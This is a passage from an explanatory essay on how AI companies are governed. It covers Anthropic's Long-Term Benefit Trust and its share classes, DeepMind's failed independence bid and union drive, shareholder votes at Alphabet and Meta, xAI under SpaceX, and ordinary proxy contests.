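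Amodei therefore has a say, though not a vote, in choosing the people who can replace most of his board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026) that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

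Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined in 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining, and Ben Bernanke joined later that year. None of these four is a technical AI researcher. Christiano, who was one, left in 2024.

thezvi concludes that the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is fair, though it matters less than it would on a committee that reviews models. The trustees' main job is choosing directors, and a former judge or central banker may be quite good at it. They would have more trouble recognising that a director had accepted a weak safety argument.

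### How the trust got its seats

Under the 2023 design, the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. Each step depended on either the passage of time or how much money Anthropic had raised. The company promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

In May 2024, the trustees appointed their first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell joined in February 2026 and almost certainly holds one of the trust's seats. When Vas Narasimhan joined in April 2026, the board had seven members and the trust's appointees held a majority for the first time.

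Critics have argued that Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board from about the end of 2024. If so, the trustees took more than a year to use the arrangement's central power. They may have been looking for good candidates, since people with the right experience and no serious conflicts of interest are scarce. OpenAI's directors failed to agree on a new director for most of 2023. But during the delay, Anthropic's founders and investors kept the control over the board that the trust was supposed to take from them.

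Kreps had left by October 2026, and accounts differ about which seat was then empty. loops put the vacancy among the trust's four seats. A Reuters report on a September draft of the prospectus, carried by The Straits Times, described the third director elected by shareholders as still to be named. This affects who controls the board today. The trust's appointees are a majority, four of the six directors, if the empty seat belongs to the shareholders, but only half if it belongs to the trust.

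The trustees can have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can. Financial Express reported from the prospectus that Narasimhan held 176,050 shares, worth about $14.6 million at the offering price of $83. Hastings and Liddell each held 9,410, worth about $780,000. Liddell and his wife were also interested in buying up to $3 million worth in the offering. A charitable fund set up by Hastings was considering buying up to $300 million worth, though he would not profit personally from that purchase. Directors of public companies usually own shares, and these personal stakes are small for such wealthy people, but directors who vote on whether to delay a model would still lose money if the share price fell.

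### Five classes of shares

Before the listing, Anthropic's founders had no extra votes. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* relays an estimate that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company. The founders of Google and Meta could rely on much larger stakes, but Anthropic's founders needed another source of votes if they wanted to keep control after a public sale.

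Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) separates votes from money almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and directors | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which has one share | The same matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| T | The LTBT, which has one share | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
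| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Google and Amazon can therefore sell their stakes at full value but cannot use them to put pressure on the board. Microsoft, by contrast, had a board observer at OpenAI for a while.

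Class E shares give employees no money. thezvi notes that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to how much of their ordinary stock they have pledged to charity, so those who pledge more get more votes. This is a sensible way to give more influence to people who care about something besides their own wealth. Some financial incentive remains, because their charities will receive more if the share price rises.

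Anthropic is a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board. That status frees it from some rules on director independence, but Anthropic has used only part of this freedom. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, sits on the nominating committee, though Financial Express reports that most directors and all members of the audit and pay committees are independent.

Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold seats that the trust elects. Reuters' account of the filing, carried by KSL, does not mention any power for the committee to block a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power in writing.

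### Why public investors always lose a vote

If the Class A shares together carry 499 votes, Founder LLC's single Class F share carries 501. If every Class A holder then supports a proposal and Founder LLC opposes it, the proposal fails 501 to 499.

Selling more stock does not change the result, because the Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For any number of Class A votes, *A*, the founders' share carries *A* × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004 × *A*. If Anthropic doubled its Class A shares, their holders would have 998 votes and the founders would have 1,002.

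The margin is wider in practice because the founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote as they like. After the offering, those shares gave each of the seven founders about 1.6% of the company's total vote, or about 11.2% together. With the Class F share, their total came to 61.3%.

Dario Amodei cannot use the Class F share alone. Four of the seven founders usually decide how its votes are cast, although some decisions need more. Even with his sister's support, he has to persuade two others. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, provided enough of them vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no say in how the share's votes are cast.

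The internal vote offers little protection if the seven founders never disagree. A columnist in NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* expects them to keep agreeing with Amodei and sees groupthink as the main danger. Former employees told the columnist that staff found it hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk. All seven founders were still at Anthropic more than five years after starting it, which is unusual for a founding team.

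The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, but the trust's one share carries the only votes in the election of the trust's directors, called Class T directors. Even if the founders won every shareholder vote, they would have no right to choose a majority of the board.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, calls the trust's authority "watered down" and says a committee the founders control can help overrule one of its four appointments, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). On that reading, the trust freely chooses three of the seven directors, the founders effectively choose another three, and the two sides may have to agree on the last.

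### Could the trust replace the chief executive?

Since the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit found, they would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees agree that he should go.
2. They ask their own directors whether they would vote for it, remove any who refuse and elect replacements.
3. The board meets, and the trust's four directors outvote the other three.

The plan could fail at each of these points. The trustees depend heavily on Anthropic for information, so they might not learn of a serious problem in time, and might not understand it if they did. They would then need qualified candidates who were willing to oppose a famous chief executive and able to keep the approach secret. Anyone they asked might well tell Amodei. OpenAI's directors avoided this risk in 2023 by consulting nobody, and then had no outside allies.

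The plan also needs all four votes. If one of the trust's seats is empty, or the founders have overruled an appointment, the result could be three against three, and Amodei would break the tie. A court might object to his casting the deciding vote on his own dismissal, but the trustees could hardly count on that. A trust-appointed director is also free to change sides once in office, because their duty is to the company and its public purpose, not to the trustees.

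Even if the board voted to remove Amodei as CEO, he would remain a director, because shareholders elect him and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. Altman lost both his job as OpenAI's CEO and his board seat in 2023, and he still returned as CEO.

Amodei might also keep his vote in Founder LLC. A founder can lose that vote by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for "cause". A dispute over whether the board had cause would therefore also affect one-seventh of the founders' voting power, and would probably end up in court.

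The staff could then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its stock when it listed, or about $44 million each on average, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). They would have strong reasons to oppose anything that sharply lowered the share price. The listing might make them less united, since they can now sell some shares without waiting for a private sale like the one the 2023 dismissal endangered, but a competitor could hire them just as easily.

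The trust's advantage over OpenAI's old board is that it has more time. Its members can replace directors gradually, ask for records and build a case over a year or two. It makes more sense for the trustees to back those efforts with the threat of dismissing the chief executive than to dismiss him without warning when they have never openly criticised the company.

### From an investors' override to a founders' override

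The trust's opponents may be able to change the trust without winning a board vote. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and stockholders could amend the arrangement together. The trustees and directors could also amend it until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic's lawyers called a "failsafe" for investors.

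The required supermajority was to rise as the technology grew more powerful. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference that relies on software to check its entries, gives the threshold as 75% of most voting shares until November 2025. It describes this as one of two routes, the other involving majorities of founders and preferred stockholders.

An early criticism of the trust centred on the failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which first appeared on AI Lab Watch in 2024, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The criticism was fair, because outsiders could not work out how many investors it would take to overrule the trust without knowing both the threshold and how the shares were divided.

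NPR reports that, since the listing, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders' votes. Any one co-founder can therefore block it, however many shares outside investors buy. This protects the trust from those investors much better than the previous rules did.

It protects the trust less well against the people the trust is most likely to disagree with. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, gave NPR the example of a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for more tests. He said the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's control rights. The employees would presumably vote through Class E, whose few votes would then bear on one of the company's most important questions.

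A single founder could save the trust in such a dispute. The trust is therefore a fairly strong safeguard against a chief executive who has lost his co-founders' confidence, but a weak one against seven founders who agree. A disagreement over a model would probably fall between these cases, with most of the founders on one side and one or two unsure. A founder who held out would then have to defy colleagues of many years while holding a stake worth more than $20 billion.

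### When the founders leave

Founder LLC's voting power is meant to end eventually. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. A supermajority of the founders can also give up the share sooner, as The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes. The Straits Times says the count includes founders' successors, so the arrangement could outlast the careers of the seven people who began it.

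Class E ends when Class F does, but the trust keeps its four seats. Class A holders would then elect the other three directors without the founders' block. The board would be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Companies once adopted such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have switched to yearly elections. A buyer who acquired every Class A share of Anthropic would still face a board majority that the trust had chosen.

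Shareholders could take those seats away from the trust only with the votes of 85% of all Class A shares, so not voting would in effect count as voting against the change. The seven founders held about 22% of Class A after the offering, enough to block the change on their own. But they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, and if they gave away all the pledged shares, they would be left with between 4% and 5% at today's share counts. A buyer with a very popular plan might then have a small chance of reaching 85%.

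If the trust's share also disappeared, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on its public purpose. But only shareholders could hold them to those provisions, and that weakness led Anthropic to create the trust.

### The pause pledge of February 2026

The structure faced something close to a real test nine months before the listing, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which matched safeguards to its models' abilities. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause for this reason if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

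Under the policy's earlier rules, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust, whose opinion was not binding. At that time, the trust's appointees made up at most half of the board, because Narasimhan did not join until April. The appointees could have blocked the change only if they had all opposed it and the rule on ties had not given Amodei the deciding vote.

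After the pause pledge ended, the trustees could still have replaced Hastings, who was already one of their directors in February, if they thought the board had betrayed the company's mission. He kept his seat and was the lead independent director by the time of the listing. Whether the trustees supported ending the pledge, accepted it reluctantly or thought it too small a reason to remove anyone, they did not treat it as grounds for changing the board.

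Any company will pause when it has little to lose. A pledge to pause is valuable because it still applies when a competitor is close behind, and Anthropic removed its pledge for exactly those circumstances. There is a respectable argument for doing so. If Anthropic stops while less careful companies continue, those companies will build the most advanced models, and Anthropic will have less money and influence to promote safety. A public benefit corporation's directors can lawfully weigh this. Still, the decision was surely one of the "key junctures", with consequences far beyond Anthropic, for which the company had said it designed the trust.

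Anthropic's actions later that spring were consistent with the new rule. In April it restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a safer model of the same class, for general use. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay Mythos for several months, "but this was at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack." The case shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some revenue for safety, but not what the trust would do if the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees did not.

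It is also uncertain who would settle such a disagreement. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the filing as identifying who can pause a release, but wants investors to test whether that person could still do so after the company missed a revenue target. Under the earlier scaling policy, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy made the decision and had to show it to the board and the trust before going ahead. The trustees would at least have known about the decision in advance, but they would have had very little time to elect different directors.

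On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure", he said. This sounds stronger than the February policy and the prospectus, in which thezvi found that Anthropic was willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Because Amodei made the promise in a speech, the trustees would be about the only people with a formal means of holding him to account if he broke it.

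### An experiment without a hard case

Anthropic has never claimed to have proved that the trust works. Its lawyers wrote in 2023 that the company regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment", and the company told investors in 2026 that parts of the design were meant to preserve flexibility if circumstances changed. It essentially replies to critics that ordinary corporate law leaves only shareholders in charge, and that some independent check is better than none. The trust's defenders can add that a carefully chosen board should rarely need correcting, so a lack of public clashes may be a sign of success.

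This is a good reason to have the trust but not to rely on it, because the trustees have never publicly had a serious conflict and nobody knows how they would behave in one. Anthropic has also made the trust's effect harder to judge by adding the founders' share of the votes. If the company behaves well over the next few years, the reason could be the trust, the founders' own views or a comfortable lead over competitors. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told investors that the design was "deviously self-serving" and that they should demand a much larger discount for it. He was judging it as an investment, but a safety advocate could reasonably complain that the founders did more to protect themselves from investors than to make themselves accountable to the trustees.

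Anthropic could make the trust easier to judge without revealing trade secrets by publishing the full trust agreement and saying, after each major change to its safety policy, whether the trustees had supported it. The trustees' choices of directors already provide some evidence. They have chosen executives from software, streaming, finance and medicine, all of whom have experience running large organisations and none of whom specialises in AI safety.

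## Google, Meta and xAI: dissent where founders hold the votes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI, personally hold voting majorities, and no separate trust elects their directors. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders vote one block of shares together and a trust elects most of the board. Few critics at Alphabet, Meta or xAI have asked for a board seat. Most have asked for an ethics board, a union or a report, and the companies have mostly refused.

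### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI lab DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. As part of the sale, Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and, as TIME reported a decade later, never to use it for military or surveillance purposes.

Neither Google nor DeepMind would say who sat on the ethics board. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk hosted a meeting of DeepMind's safety council at SpaceX and afterward considered the council worthless. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. That gave Google a fair reason to be wary of letting outsiders see its research, but the secrecy also left DeepMind's founders with a safeguard that nobody outside could check.

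The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal form. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to Singh's summary of a Wall Street Journal report (*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, 2021). In Britain that usually means a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control such powerful AI, according to a copy of The Verge's article on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

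A spin-out would have changed little if Google had kept most of the votes. A company without shareholders would have been legally free of Google, but it would still have needed someone to pay for its staff and computers. OpenAI's nonprofit depended on Microsoft in this way in 2023.

Google ended the talks in April 2021, seven years after the sale. Singh reported that an ethics board would review DeepMind's work, and that most of its members would be Google executives. DeepMind's founders had wanted to restrain those executives.

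Google gave no detailed public reason for refusing, but money explains much of the decision. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off about £1.1 billion of its debt. Alphabet's shareholders could reasonably have asked why it should keep funding a lab that might then withhold its best work. DeepMind's founders had little leverage because they had already sold their shares. They could threaten to leave, but in 2021 few other backers would have covered losses of that size.

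In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. Although he had lost the argument over independence, he now led a much larger organisation. In August 2026 he stopped running the unit day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive.

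Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says the lab keeps its research autonomy. Hassabis's new title does not give him a vote on Alphabet's board, and he was not among the ten nominees in the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

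Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that did not serve its financial interests. By leaving, Dean got something close to what DeepMind's founders had failed to negotiate, although Google will invest in his company and supply its computing power.

### The ethics council of 2019

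On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Its members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy;
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician;
- Joanna Bryson and De Kai, both computer scientists;
- William Burns, a former American diplomat;
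- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information;
- Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company;
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Acquisti withdrew within days. On 1 April a group of employees published a petition to remove James, citing her public opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her views on immigration. More than 2,000 employees signed it. Floridi called her appointment a grave error. Google had wanted a range of political opinion on the council, at a time when Republicans in Washington were accusing the company of bias against conservatives. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had never met.

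Only about 2% of Google's workforce signed the petition, so it does not show that most employees objected to James. The signatories succeeded partly because the council was easy to give up, since it could not block a project and had no duty to publish its advice. Employees had forced Google out of a military contract the year before, so they already had more influence than the council would have had, and they lost nothing when it closed. They might have been more reluctant to oppose a council that could block such contracts.

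Google had chosen the council's members without consulting its staff, so employees had no reason to defend a selection they disliked. Consulting them would have revealed the objection to James before the announcement. It would not have settled who should represent conservatives, or anyone else outside the company, on a body that advises on technology the public uses. Yoshino and Lemos recommend that overseers be removable only for cause. That rule would have protected the council from a sudden closure, but it would also have kept James on it.

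The employees could remove an outsider but did not gain a seat of their own. Google is not known to have created another external council like it.

### Staff protests over military work

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract under which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that commitment in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

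Staff had already begun to protest again by May 2024, when about 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to TIME. The same year Google fired employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In March 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*.

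Google still agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report by The Information that the terms exclude domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give Google no right to control or veto the government's decisions about use. An ethics board at DeepMind could therefore have opposed the contract before Google signed it, but could have done little about any particular use afterwards.

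### The union drive at DeepMind

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). A year later, 98% of the CWU members who voted at DeepMind backed a formal bid for recognition. In May 2026 the staff asked Google to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, and gave management ten working days to reply. Their demands, as listed in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, were:

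- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries;
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body for ethics oversight;
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

An independent ethics body is close to what DeepMind's founders asked for when they sold the company. A Google spokesperson replied that at this stage there had been "no vote to unionise". This was correct in the sense that only union members had voted, so the 98% figure does not reflect what other staff wanted.

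Months of meetings followed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had sent the matter to human resources staff who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and had acted in good faith from the start. Both statements come from Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot.

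The result of such a ballot would bind Google. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon and that the unions would represent about 1,200 people if more voted yes than no. The organisers hoped that over half the office would vote.

Winning union recognition would not give the staff a governance seat. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) pointed out that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. If the state compelled Google to recognise the union, Google would have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays but could refuse to discuss an ethics board. The organisers want their collective agreement to include a right to refuse certain projects, which is closer to an ordinary term of employment, but Google would have to grant it voluntarily.

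The employees' labour is a stronger source of pressure than the law. Some have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to bring major improvements to products such as Gemini. Google is poorly placed to absorb further delays. Company sources told Axios that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late partly because of low morale, and Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) lists the fight over defence contracts among the causes of DeepMind's difficult year. But DeepMind's staff seem to have less leverage than OpenAI's had in 2023, when employees wanted the same thing as Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and had jobs waiting there. DeepMind's staff are asking Google to turn away customers, and several of its competitors have signed similar deals with the Pentagon.

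Sofia Liguori worked at DeepMind on managing electricity grids. She helped organise a demonstration in February 2026, and after the Pentagon deal she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She resigned in October over current military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse, as Biddle (2026) put it in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She thinks petitions were not enough and staff should have gone on strike. Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians, and told the BBC it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles.

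Liguori's departure did get a concession on another subject, a contract clause that barred her from criticising Google for life. She revealed the restriction, and Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, published the clause from his own agreement, which made no exception for whistleblowing. Nine days later, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 3 November Google said it had removed the lifetime restriction for new hires.

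Existing contracts still contain the clause. British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, but a researcher has to judge whether a particular warning qualifies. Google gave up almost nothing by making the change. It would give up more by conceding on the military contracts, where it has conceded nothing since 2024.

Google also made an agreement with another union, Prospect, in November, just after new British rules on workplace access took effect. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* describes the agreement as giving Prospect a right to speak to Google's British staff, which is much less than union recognition.

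### Alphabet's shareholders vote on government use of AI

Investors raised the same question at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026. In Proposal 11, they asked for a report on how gaps in the company's data oversight could lead its products to assist government surveillance, censorship and targeting. They cited Project Nimbus as a contract that might not fit Alphabet's own data principles. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the campaign, wanted to know whether Google could see how governments used its technology and would step in if it found misuse.

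Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that more than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion under management supported the proposal, and that Norway's sovereign wealth fund would vote for it against the wishes of Alphabet's management. But the 40 investors held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's stock, roughly 0.05% of the company. They did not expect to win but hoped that publicity would lead to a review. Alphabet's board replied that it already had a layered privacy framework and published a great deal about it.

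Proposal 11 received 744 million votes, with 11,588 million against, or 6.01% of the votes cast, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The other nine shareholder proposals also failed. Proposal 11 could still return, because a proposal that gets at least 5% on its first vote can normally be resubmitted the following year.

### The count without the founders

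Alphabet does not publish how each shareholder voted, but its filings allow an estimate of the support among everyone except Page and Brin.

1. Alphabet's shares carried 14,181 million votes. Page held 27.4% of them and Brin 25.3%, which makes 52.7%, or about 7,474 million votes.
2. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes for, against or in abstention on Proposal 11. Without the founders' votes, 4,897 million remain.
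3. The 744 million votes in favour are 15.2% of that remainder.

This assumes both founders voted all their shares and neither supported the proposal. If they left some shares unvoted, or voted some in favour, support among other shareholders was below 15.2%. The calculation leaves out shares for which brokers had no voting instructions, as Alphabet's own count does.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* instead excludes all Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. This also excludes other insiders, so the figures are higher. The table applies both methods to five of the proposals.

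| Proposal | Official result | Without Page and Brin | Without any Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. One vote per share | 31.1% | 78.6% | 95.9% |
| 11. Report on data oversight, including government use | 6.0% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| 12. AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| 13. Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| 14. Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 30.9% | 37.6% |

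The founders' votes decided the question of equal voting rights. Supporters of equal voting give a similar figure for the 2025 meeting, 98% of unaffiliated Class A votes, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. But all four proposals on data and AI would have failed even without the founders' votes. Critics of Alphabet's military work therefore lacked the support of most other investors as well as that of Page and Brin. Some large funds might consider these proposals more carefully if their votes could change the outcome, but the count doesn't show how many.

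Proposal 12 came closest to creating a formal oversight seat, since it would have made a specific committee responsible for AI. The board answered that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee probably resulted from a lawsuit, though *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as the one case in which a proposal influenced the company. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee, and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, to settle a derivative suit that pension funds had brought over its antitrust troubles. Suing gave the funds leverage they lacked as voters, since they could never have outvoted Page and Brin. The committee met once in 2025, and its remit covers legal and operational risks in general, so its value for AI is still unproven.

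### Meta

All ten shareholder proposals at Meta's 2026 meeting failed too. A proposal for a report on oversight of the data used for AI got about 10% of the vote, and a proposal for one vote per share got about 26%. Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes. If he opposed both proposals and every other shareholder voted, the report got about 25% of the other shareholders' votes and equal voting got about 65%. Some of them surely did not vote, which would make the true percentages higher.

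Most of Meta's other shareholders therefore seem to want a say that only Zuckerberg can give them. They can still sue, and in July 2025, on the second day of trial, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a derivative suit over Facebook's handling of users' privacy, in which shareholders had sought $8 billion in damages. Meta's Oversight Board does not give shareholders a vote on how the company builds AI.

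### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. The company dropped that status in May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. CNBC first reported the change more than a year later. It had little practical effect, because only shareholders could have enforced the public purpose and Musk controlled xAI.

xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. A subsidiary's owner chooses its directors, so anyone who wants a say over xAI now has to get it from SpaceX.

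Musk kept control of SpaceX when it went public in 2026. The Class B shares he controls elect 51% of the directors, which would be five on a board of nine. He also has a majority of the votes for the other four, so no candidate can win a seat against his wishes, and the board cannot dismiss him.

Shareholders can hardly bring the kind of lawsuits that worked at Alphabet and Meta either, because of SpaceX's arbitration rules and the huge stake a plaintiff would need. Texas also lets listed companies restrict shareholder proposals to investors who own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares, and who ask holders of two-thirds of the votes for support. Unhappy investors can sell their shares, which puts some pressure on the price but doesn't weaken Musk's voting control.

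Employees can resign, and at least half of xAI's 12 founders (counting Musk) had left by February 2026. One of those who left, Igor Babuschkin, said he would fund AI safety research. None is known to have made staying conditional on a formal check on Musk. Some staff can also use the reporting channels in California's frontier AI law.

Officials have had more success in restraining xAI than anyone inside the company is known to have had. In January 2026 people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. California's attorney general and Britain's media regulator opened investigations, several other governments threatened action, and within weeks X restricted the feature. Musk's votes did not protect him, since regulators can fine a company or order it to stop without a shareholder's consent.

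## Boardroom contests in ordinary companies, compared with the lab disputes

Mark Zuckerberg can decide any shareholder vote at Meta by himself, but nobody can do that at most large American companies. Their votes are spread among index funds, pension funds and individuals, so an investor with a small stake has a real chance of winning board seats in a proxy contest. A proxy is a form that lets someone else cast a shareholder's votes.

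### How a proxy contest runs

An activist investor first buys shares, often quietly. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company and wants to influence it has five business days to disclose the stake and any plans for the company. Passive investors can file a shorter form. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, questioned whether large funds that press management for changes can still use the shorter form. Many passive funds then changed how they deal with companies, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). This matters to activists because they usually need those funds' votes to win.

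The activist then nominates its candidates. Company bylaws typically allow about a month for this, three or four months before the annual meeting. Candidates fill in long questionnaires about their interests, and a company may reject a nomination over a missing answer, which can lead to a lawsuit.

The company and the activist both file proxy statements with the SEC. The activist must disclose its holdings, its recent trades in the company's shares, any arrangements with its candidates and what it expects to spend. Since 2022, each side's voting card has had to list every candidate. Previously, most shareholders had to use one side's card and could not easily combine candidates from both. The activist must also ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support.

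Many funds buy voting advice from proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis. Jennifer Longhurst, who advises on contests in Canada, said the two firms often support some candidates from each side, so both sides learn that neither will win outright (Diligence Market Intelligence's *Three Questions With Jennifer Longhurst* (2026)). The advisers backed activists' candidates more often in 2025, but their support had less influence, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers.

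The candidates with the most votes win. If a board has ten seats and an activist nominates two people, 12 candidates compete and the bottom two lose. The activist can therefore concentrate on the board's two weakest members. Saffari's *2026 Proxy Season Review* finds that the new card has made a single seat easier to win and a majority of the board nearly impossible to win.

### Most activists settle

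Of the 98 campaigns that Saffari counted as concluded in 2026, only six went to a vote. Activists gained 58 board seats, 57 of them through settlements. In a typical settlement, the company appoints one or two new directors and the activist promises not to campaign against it for a year or so.

Other counts show the same pattern. The Legal 500's *Shareholder Activism In The Energy Sector* (2026) reports that activists won 87 board seats worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, 67 of them through 32 settlements at American companies. Its *Shareholder Activism In The Utility Sector* (2026) reports that larger American companies agreed to a record 52 settlements in 2025, while two proxy fights and one major campaign against sitting directors went to a vote.

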